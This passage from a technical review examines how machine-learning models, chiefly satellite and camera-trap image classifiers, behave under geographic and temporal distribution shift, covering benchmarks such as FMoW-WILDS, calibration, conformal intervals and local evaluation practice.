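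*Chaos Is a LADDER*, from July 2026, also combines separate classifiers for different domains, but it weights them by the appearance of the test images instead of by coordinates. LADDER first trains one encoder to extract content, which should help predict the label, and another to extract style, which should help identify the domain. A further penalty discourages the content encoder from revealing the domain. LADDER then freezes both encoders and fits one classifier per training domain on the content features.

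To make predictions for a new domain, LADDER needs a set of unlabelled images from it. It compares the distribution of their styles with that of each training domain and keeps the K closest domains. With d_e as the distance to domain e, the weights are

w_e = exp(−d_e/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/τ)

where the sum runs over the K closest domains and τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. For distances of 1, 2 and 4 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. LADDER then averages the classifiers' scores with these weights, which are the same for every image in the new domain.

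The method assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. This seems plausible if style reflects climate or building materials, but it could fail if style mainly reflects the satellite or season, since two regions photographed by the same sensor may still use their buildings differently.

The paper derives an upper bound on the error in the blended classifier's parameters. One term grows as the smallest training domain gets smaller, because its classifier and style are harder to estimate. Another term is proportional to (K/E)^(1/m), where E is the number of training domains and m is the number of dimensions along which domain styles vary. This second term measures how far the new domain is likely to be from its nearest neighbours.

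For FMoW-WILDS, reducing one of these two terms increases the other. The second term is 0.45 times its constant when the five regions are the domains, K = 1 and m = 2. It falls to 0.13 times its constant with 55 combinations of region and training year, but the African domains then average only 144 images each. The theory therefore favours many large domains, which Africa lacks.

The paper reports gains in overall and group-averaged accuracy on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam grouped by location. The main score on FMoW-WILDS, however, is worst-region accuracy, and a method can improve both reported measures without becoming more accurate on images from Africa. A comparison with ERM should also take into account that LADDER receives a whole set of unlabeled test images before its first prediction, although it does not change its networks.

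### Does in-distribution accuracy predict the result?

If higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy always meant higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, researchers could work on ID accuracy and mostly ignore the shift. Older theory doesn't guarantee this. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the distributions, so when that distance is large, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy.

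The nearly straight line that Miller and colleagues found on FMoW-WILDS is a much tighter relation, now known as accuracy on the line. It appears after rescaling each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The line fits worst-region accuracy (R² above 0.98) as closely as it fits average accuracy. Changing the model settings, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line but did not shift the line itself.

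"Accuracy on the Line" proves that, in a simple case, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can rise linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy after a probit transform of both. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves them along a random direction. A linear classifier trained only on the old data doesn't depend on that direction, so in many dimensions the random movement hardly affects its accuracy. Its transformed OOD accuracy is then close to α/γ times its transformed ID accuracy. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 84% ID accuracy gets about 76% on the new data, and one with 98% gets about 92%. Extra pre-training data can break the pattern by providing information about the direction of the shift.

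A straight line means only that ID accuracy predicts how models rank and roughly how well each will do on this particular test set; the shift can still lower their accuracy.

Even with an R² of 0.984, models with the same ID accuracy can differ meaningfully in worst-region accuracy. Suppose the models' transformed worst-region accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4, or roughly 14 percentage points at these levels. The typical distance from the line is then √(1 − 0.984) × 0.4 ≈ 0.05, or about 2 percentage points when accuracy is around 32%. This is as large as the differences between ERM, IRM, CORAL and Group DRO in the first WILDS results. ID accuracy therefore can't reliably rank similar training methods, though it can distinguish a weak network from a strong one.

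Methods that use coordinates may not follow the line. The CLIP models of Crasto and Rolf in the table above have average OOD accuracies between 66.0% and 67.1%, but their worst-region accuracies range from 47.6% to 55.8%. If ID accuracy predicted both measures as tightly for these models as for the earlier ones, models with similar averages would also have similar worst-region accuracies. Crasto and Rolf do not report accuracy on the earlier test images, so their results don't show directly whether D³G lies above the line.

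### The argument that such benchmarks are misspecified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat the line as a sign that the benchmark may be flawed. Many domain generalisation methods aim to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. Relying on them should raise a model's ID accuracy and lower its OOD accuracy. They argue that if higher ID accuracy nearly always goes with higher OOD accuracy, the test data lack the kind of shift that would expose this reliance. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose it, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

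The shift has to be large enough, because a small one can still favor a model that relies on a shortcut. In a hypothetical example, a classifier must distinguish cows from camels, and 95% of the training images show cows on grass or camels on sand. Model A uses only the background, so it scores 95% in-distribution. Model B uses only the animal and scores 85% on any background. If the background matches the animal in 90% of the test images, Model A still wins by 90% to 85%. Model B scores higher only if the background matches in fewer than 85% of them.

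Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. It would do well on test images that also contain tubes but could miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. The article recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and choose models using tests that reflect their intended use.

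FMoW-WILDS has one of the clearest lines of any realistic shift, so by this criterion it is a poor test of whether a method removes spurious correlations. That could help explain why IRM gained nothing there in 2021. Satellite models may still use shortcuts that hold in both the earlier and the later images and would fail only under some other shift.

Choosing only datasets where ID and OOD accuracy do not follow a line is less convincing as a general rule, because it would favour one cause of failure over others that may be more common in satellite work. Having too few African images, for example, is a problem even if no feature is misleading. Koh and colleagues built FMoW-WILDS to measure the effect of newer images and uneven regional coverage, and a benchmark can do that whether or not the models form a line. Miller and colleagues also left open whether raising ID accuracy is the best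 way to raise OOD accuracy, so they are not committed to the view that robustness methods are unnecessary.

The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide exceptions within the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to find them, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which test images each one gets right. An optimiser then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. They check the result by measuring the correlation again on models not used in the search.

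One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, has camera-trap pictures from three cameras for training and a fourth for testing. Over all 6,122 test pictures, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89. On a selected subset of 1,000, it was −0.77, so models that did better at the familiar cameras tended to do worse on these pictures. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the pictures left out tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified pictures, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation.

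Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower could include about three quarters of the test images in a chest X-ray dataset but only 6% of those in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues accordingly write in the conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, whereas they wrote "is often" in the preprint.

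Testing on separate models guards against choosing a subset where the negative correlation holds only for the models used to find it, but both steps use the same images. A stronger check would be to describe the subset in advance, for example as infrared pictures of partly hidden animals, and then collect new pictures that fit the description. A negative correlation in those pictures too would be much better evidence of a shortcut that affects future data.

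FMoW-WILDS is not among the datasets in OODSelect, so the paper does not show whether accuracy on some FMoW-WILDS images falls as ID accuracy rises. Worst-region accuracy rises with ID accuracy, but accuracy on a smaller group, such as recent images of African schools, might fall. Miller and colleagues trained 592 models on FMoW-WILDS, close to the 610 that Salaudeen and colleagues needed for a stable correlation on a WILDS dataset of tumour images. Saved predictions from the 592 models could therefore support a first search for such a group.

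## How well the benchmarks stand in for deployment

A higher worst-region score on FMoW-WILDS helps an aid agency only if the benchmark's images, task and split resemble the agency's own work. Koh and colleagues built WILDS with this in mind, consulting experts in each field and judging how realistic the data, task and split were in every dataset.

A benchmark's data are realistic if a user could plausibly collect them and give them to a model. Scans from a modern machine are realistic for a well-equipped hospital, but perhaps not for a clinic with older equipment. The task and metric are realistic if a high score means success in a real application. Conservationists may want to know how many animals of each species live in an area, so naming the species in each picture is a useful but less realistic task. The split is realistic if the same difference between training and test data could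 arise in deployment. Training a pedestrian detector on daytime photographs and testing it on night photographs is unrealistic, because anyone building a real detector would include night photographs in training.

These criteria give WILDS an advantage over benchmarks that blur images or change their colours. Koh and colleagues cite research in which a method made models more robust on a standard vision dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

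FMoW-WILDS splits its data by date, which matches deployment well, since a satellite model always has to classify images newer than its labels. Its task is less realistic, because every image shows a site from one of 62 categories, whereas an agency looking for hospitals would have to search whole countries, where most images show none. If one image in 1,000 contains a hospital, a model that detects 80% of hospitals and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images would be right in only about 7% of its alarms. Accuracy on FMoW-WILDS is weak evidence of how well a model would do in such a search.

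### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues kept a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. That makes sense for a benchmark meant for developing better methods, but WILDS therefore can't show how often a change of place hurts performance. If three of ten candidate datasets had a drop of 20 points and the other seven had a drop of 1 point, the average drop would be 6.7 points across all ten but 20 points across the three that were kept.

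One dataset that Koh and colleagues left out contains driving images from BDD100K, a collection of pictures from tens of thousands of drivers. They trained a model on 53,277 images from New York to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, bicycles and traffic lights, appeared in each picture. Its accuracy, averaged over the nine kinds, was 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on 9,477 images from California.

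This is good evidence that moving a model to a new place can be almost harmless, but New York and California are both wealthy parts of the same country, with similar vehicles and road signs. The task was also easy, and the harm from a shift depends on the task as well as the place. Other researchers have found larger drops on BDD100K when a model has to draw a box around each object or label every pixel. Koh and colleagues suggest that recognising tail lights at night is enough to detect a car but not to outline it.

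WILDS also excludes shifts that look too hard, because Koh and colleagues wanted problems that a better training method could solve. They rejected a genetics dataset partly because no model they trained could fit all its cell types at once. A user's own shift could be harmless or too hard for any training method to fix, and WILDS contains few examples of either.

### Places missing from the test set

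Coverage is a further problem. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, treats the accuracy of a map as a property of a target population D, such as every point on a global grid or every district in a set of countries:

A(D) = F({(ŷ(ℓ), y(ℓ)) : ℓ in D})

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the prediction at location ℓ, y(ℓ) is the true value, and F is a measure such as average accuracy. A test set can estimate A(D) without further assumptions if it is a probability sample of D, with known chances of selection, and researchers collect it independently of the training data. The estimate then weights each test location by the inverse of its chance of selection.

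The fMoW test images don't meet this condition. Christie and colleagues took their candidate sites from volunteer-made maps, so a clinic that nobody had mapped could not be selected. Rolf also cites evidence that commercial satellites cover regions of high commercial value more thoroughly. The volunteer photographs in iNat-Biomes have similar gaps. A test set collected in the same way as the training set has few images of the places where the model had the least training data.

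Weighting can correct part of this. An area-weighted estimate divides the target area into parts, measures accuracy in each, and averages the results by land area instead of by number of test images. Leaving out Antarctica, Asia has about 33% of the world's land, the Americas 31%, Africa 22%, Europe 8% and Oceania 6%. With the regional accuracies of the FMoW-WILDS baseline, this gives

0.33 × 55.4 + 0.31 × 55.7 + 0.22 × 32.3 + 0.08 × 55.6 + 0.06 × 59.1 ≈ 50.6%

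which is 2.4 points below the ordinary average of 53.0%. Land area is not necessarily the right weight. For a model that identifies schools, the number of schools in each region would be better.

This correction fixes the balance between continents but not within them. Over half of fMoW's African sequences come from four countries, so giving Africa ten times the weight would mostly increase the weight of those four. Reweighting can't account for places with no test images. The only remedy is to collect new labels there, and according to *Mission Critical* (2024), a paper on machine learning for satellite data, high-quality and evenly sampled labels are scarce.

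A probability sample can also correct the totals that users take from a map. Suppose a map shows cropland on 10% of a country. In a random sample of checked locations, 80% of those mapped as cropland are cropland, and so are 5% of those mapped as something else. The estimated true share is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%, so the map understates the total by a fifth. *Better, Not Just More* (2023), a review of data quality in Earth observation, describes resampling methods that add confidence intervals to such estimates of accuracy and area.

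### Checking whether a new place looks familiar

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose using unlabelled data from a new region to map a model's area of applicability, which they define as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. The method has four steps:

1. Put all the predictors, such as rainfall and temperature, on the same scale by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
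2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model, so that irrelevant differences hardly count.
3. For each new location k, find the distance to the most similar training point i and divide it by the average distance d̄ between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, DI(k) = min over i of d(k, i) / d̄.
4. Calculate the same index for every training point, using only training points from other cross-validation folds. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold, and any new location above it is outside the area of applicability.

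Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile as the threshold after testing several on 972 simulated mapping tasks. They generated the response variable from European climate data, so they knew its true value everywhere, and trained random forests on 25 to 100 points. Inside the area of applicability, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. Outside it, the true error was considerably higher.

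A prediction inside the area of applicability isn't necessarily good, since even a poor model with a large cross-validation error has such an area. The index also can't detect concept shift, because it compares only the predictors. The simulations did not test this limitation, since the same climate always produced the same response.

The index depends on a single nearest neighbour, so one odd training point can make a whole landscape seem similar to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes later software that addresses this weakness by measuring local density, the number of training points within the threshold distance of a new location. A prediction deserves more trust at a location with 40 similar training points than at a location with one.

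For an image network, the natural choice is to measure distance between the network's internal features instead of between climate variables. This works only if unfamiliar images produce unfamiliar features, and the research on cloudy images described below shows that they don't always do so.

### Variation inside a group

A worst-group score, whether the groups are regions or biomes, is a reliable guide to deployment only if the mix of images within each group stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 60% of images from northern Africa and 20% of images from the rest of the continent, and 30% of the African test images come from the north. Its accuracy for Africa is 32%, close to the real FMoW-WILDS baseline. A user in Kinshasa would get 20%, although the worst-region score seems to imply at least 32% everywhere.

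*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* provides direct evidence of this problem. In its experiment on bird images, most methods' worst-group accuracy fell after the species mix of a minority group changed. The researchers made this change only by reassigning existing images between training and testing, without adding noise or outside images. They argue that small groups are especially vulnerable because a few examples may not represent the group well.

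Their remedy extends group DRO, which keeps each group's distribution P_g fixed. The new method lets each group move to a nearby distribution Q_g, and trains for the worst case within this limit:

W(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε / √n_g

W, a Wasserstein distance, here measures how far examples have to move in the network's feature space to turn one distribution into the other. The group has n_g training examples, and ε sets the overall amount of caution. With the FMoW-WILDS regions as groups, the limit for Africa would be √(34,816 / 1,582) ≈ 4.7 times as wide as the limit for Europe.

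The choice of distance matters because some alternatives can only reweight the training images, while a Wasserstein distance also allows for images slightly different from any of them. That suits a region with few examples. But if the later African images show kinds of scene far from anything in training, small changes in feature space won't cover them.

This evidence comes from birds pasted onto backgrounds, so it doesn't show how much a change within a real continent would lower the score. Anyone could measure this on FMoW-WILDS by scoring the same predictions separately for northern, western, eastern, central and southern Africa. Some regions would have few images and therefore wide error ranges, but a range of, say, 20 to 40% for central Africa would still be more useful to someone working there than a precise figure for the whole continent.

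### Exposure to the test images and repeated use

Benchmark images are public, so large networks may have been pre-trained on them. The effect on the score would depend on the text that accompanied the images. A web page with an iNaturalist photograph usually names the species, so a network trained on captioned web images could learn the label along with the image. A satellite image without a caption provides much less information about its label.

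Pre-training can also remove the time gap between the training and test images in FMoW-WILDS, even if no test images leak. Pre-training on the whole fMoW training set, for example, would include the later images that Koh and colleagues removed. CLIP dates from 2021, so its web images could include satellite pictures from 2016 or later. That might help explain why CLIP without later labels did almost as well in the worst region as the older network did with them. But CLIP is a much larger network, so their similar results are only weak evidence that its training data included later images.

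Koh and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for methods that use extra data. This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show whether the extra data overlap with the test set. Where the pre-training data are public, researchers can search them for copies of the test images. Otherwise, they can test the model on photographs of the same species or kinds of building taken after the model's training ended. If accuracy falls sharply on new images that are equally difficult, earlier exposure to the test images is a likely reason.

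Repeated use of a test set can inflate scores even if no model was trained on its images. Researchers publish the methods that work on the official test set and abandon those that don't, which has the same effect as picking the best of 50 versions of a model on iNat-Biomes. If 50 methods were equally good and their errors on the African test images were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2 points better than it is. That is far too little to explain the rise in worst-region accuracy since the first WILDS results.

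A larger risk is having so few test domains, which Koh and colleagues explicitly warn developers about. The baseline's worst-region score on FMoW-WILDS comes from a single domain, Africa in 2016 and 2017. If a method's benefit varied between domains with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 50 equally good methods on one domain would look almost 7 points better there than its average over many domains. Adding test images from the same domain wouldn't reduce that gap.

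The genetics dataset that Koh and colleagues rejected shows how different two domains can be. They trained the same model several times with different random seeds and tested each run on two kinds of cell absent from training. For one protein, the runs that did better on one kind of cell tended to do worse on the other, so the best run on the first would probably have been the wrong choice for the second.

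### Confidence scores and prediction intervals

Users also need to know when to distrust a prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin S_b:

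ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) · |accuracy(S_b) − confidence(S_b)|

If a model is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.30.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured calibration for 16 image encoders, including eight geospatial foundation models. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small output layer on top. On clear images from four classification datasets, the geospatial models had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034. Encoders trained on everyday photographs had almost the same results, with 83.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

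They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, each at five levels of severity. With cloud at the third level, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the models became overconfident. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same three colour channels, ECE rose to 0.44 for the geospatial models and 0.25 for the others. Calibration on clear images was also a poor guide to which encoder would be best calibrated in cloud. The correlation between the clear and cloudy rankings was only 0.07 for calibration, compared with 0.39 for accuracy, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings.

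Two standard corrections did not fix the problem: temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make it less confident, and averaging five separately trained output layers. A third roughly halved the ECE in severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Sending the least confident predictions to a person didn't help much, because many wrong answers also had high confidence scores.

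These shifts change image quality, not location, so they can't show how overconfident a model trained in Europe would be in Africa. They still matter in deployment, because users can't always wait for a clear day. Christie and colleagues discarded cloudy images, so fMoW scores measure performance on unusually clear ones.

Lehmann and colleagues also found that the geospatial models' internal features changed less under cloud and other damage than those of the general encoders, even though the features lost just as much useful information. A check that uses those features to flag unfamiliar images might therefore miss a badly clouded one. Anyone who uses an area of applicability with such a network should first test it on images that the network gets wrong.

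None of the 152 papers on geospatial foundation models in one review reported a measure of calibration. Accuracy leaderboards therefore can't help a user decide which predictions to check by hand.

*Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (Adjei, Abotsi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about place. It models fine-particle air pollution across Africa using about 2.07 million readings from 404 monitoring stations in 29 countries. On stations left out of training, the model explained only 13% of the variation in pollution. Earlier models for parts of Africa had explained 80 to 91% when their developers split the data at random.

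The uncertainty intervals come from split conformal prediction, which sets aside some of the training data, measures the model's errors on them, and finds the error size q that about 90% of these errors do not exceed. The interval for a new prediction ŷ is ŷ − q to ŷ + q. It should contain the true value at least 90% of the time if the new data come from the same distribution as the data set aside.

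| Region | Stations | Share of variation explained | True values inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 48 | 24.1% | 91.2% |
| West Africa | 112 | 18.7% | 90.5% |
| Southern Africa | 116 | 21.8% | 89.8% |
| Central Africa | 31 | 6.2% | 82.1% |
| East Africa | 97 | −8.3% | 65.3% |

In East Africa, the intervals missed the true value more than a third of the time, and the model did worse than always predicting the average. A shortage of stations doesn't explain this, because North Africa had half as many and almost exactly the intended coverage. Adjei and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to differences in humidity and in the height of the air layer that traps pollution near the ground. Their analysis also suggests that in East Africa the model used humidity as a stand-in for local pollution sources missing from its data, such as burning vegetation. If so, there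 was a concept shift as well as a covariate shift.

The exact figures need checking. The method described gives every prediction in a test an interval of the same width, and each test included stations from all five regions, yet the reported average width is 72.6 micrograms per cubic metre in East Africa and 38.2 in North Africa. The reliability ratings depend on the variation explained and the width of the interval, but not on how often the interval contains the true value, so a region could get a better rating from narrow, misleading intervals.

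### Whether progress elsewhere carries over

Most new image models don't come with scores on geographic benchmarks, so users often have to judge them by general tests such as ImageNet. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects from around the world. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions.

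For each point of accuracy that models gained on ImageNet, they gained an average of 1.44 points on harder versions of it, such as sketches or objects in unusual positions, but only 0.53 points on DollarStreet. Accuracy on DollarStreet also improved almost twice as fast for European images as for African ones, so the gap between Europe and Africa was more than three times as large for the strongest models as for the weakest.

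That last result is less serious than it sounds, because accuracy can rise in every region while the gap between regions widens. For example, a model that is right 25% of the time in Europe and 20% in Africa has a gap of 5 points, partly because it is bad everywhere. A later model with 80% and 65% has a gap of 15 points but is far more useful in both places. On DollarStreet, the older ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, Richards and colleagues found no clear relation between ImageNet accuracy and the gap, so their evidence that progress makes regional gaps worse comes from only one of their two datasets, DollarStreet.

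Their more reliable finding is that general improvements in models don't close the gap between regions. On FMoW-WILDS, for example, replacing the old network with CLIP raised average and worst-region accuracy by similar amounts. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative images reduced the gap by over two thirds on both datasets. A modest amount of suitable data may therefore narrow the gap more than a larger network would.

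Newer models continue to improve on average. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports results on Dollar Street and GeoDE for a family of models trained on images and text. From the smallest model to a much larger one that uses higher-resolution images, accuracy without task-specific training rose from 50.5% to 55.2% on Dollar Street and from 90.6% to 95.3% on GeoDE. The gain was 4.7 points on each, but it halved the errors on GeoDE and removed less than a tenth of those on Dollar Street. A user who looked only at GeoDE would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. These figures are averages over all regions, so they don't show whether the gaps between regions narrowed.

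ImageNet accuracy is an even less certain guide to performance on specialised tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several of the datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

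### User prompts from different places

Language models face a similar problem when their users live somewhere new. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million requests to OpenAI's models. They divided the prompts by date, type of user and location. For location, they compared nine cities or states, including California, Paris and Tokyo, in all 72 ordered pairs.

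For each pair, they trained one copy of a small language model on prompts from the first place and another on an equal number from the second. Both copies then answered new prompts from the second place, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The test is the same for both copies, and only the source of the training data differs. Koh and colleagues wanted to make this comparison but lacked the data.

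Prompts differed much more between places than over time. The average similarity was 0.05 between places and 0.54 between periods, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Across all three kinds of shift, the model trained on other data lost an average of 73% of the comparisons. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin and still give acceptable answers, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

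The study included only English prompts, so the users in Paris and Tokyo may be quite unlike most people there. A few heavy users could also have written many of the prompts from one place, which would give a model trained on their earlier prompts an advantage on their later ones. Putting different users in the training and test sets for each place would separate the effect of geography from the effect of familiar users. Without that split, the results are better evidence that small models benefit from training on their own users' prompts than that location causes the benefit.

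### What to measure locally

Anyone who wants to use a model in a particular place needs a test set from that place. The first step is to decide what the test set should represent, such as every school in a district or every hectare of farmland. Drawing test locations at random from a complete list or grid then gives a fair estimate, even if some are close to training points. About 400 independent locations are enough to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points, and about 100 to within 10. If part of the area is especially important, such as remote villages, it needs its own sample of that size.

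Random sampling isn't always possible, because some places are too dangerous or expensive to visit. As a partial substitute, Rolf describes choosing test points whose distances from the training data match those of the places where the model will be used. Rolf also recommends comparing the model with a simple one that uses only location. If the simple model does equally well, the images add little, and the original model's accuracy may not hold outside the places with labels.

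Half of the local labels should go into the training data and the other half should be kept for scoring. This mixed-to-test comparison shows whether local data would improve the model or the task is just difficult there. The two halves should come from different sites, preferably different towns or farms, because the wheat results in WILDS were partly due to training and testing on the same field.

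Prediction intervals also need local data. A 90% conformal interval requires at least nine local errors, and with 100 independent ones, its true coverage will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Repeated readings from one station aren't independent, so the number of stations matters more than the number of readings. The 97 East African stations in the air-quality data would be nearly enough to correct the intervals there, although the corrected intervals might be too wide to be useful.

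Test results also become less reliable over time. Models were less accurate on newer images in FMoW-WILDS, so a user should label a small new sample every year or after any change of satellite, camera or survey method. If accuracy has fallen, the sample can help show whether the new images look different from the training images, the categories have become more or less common, or the same kind of image now has a different label.
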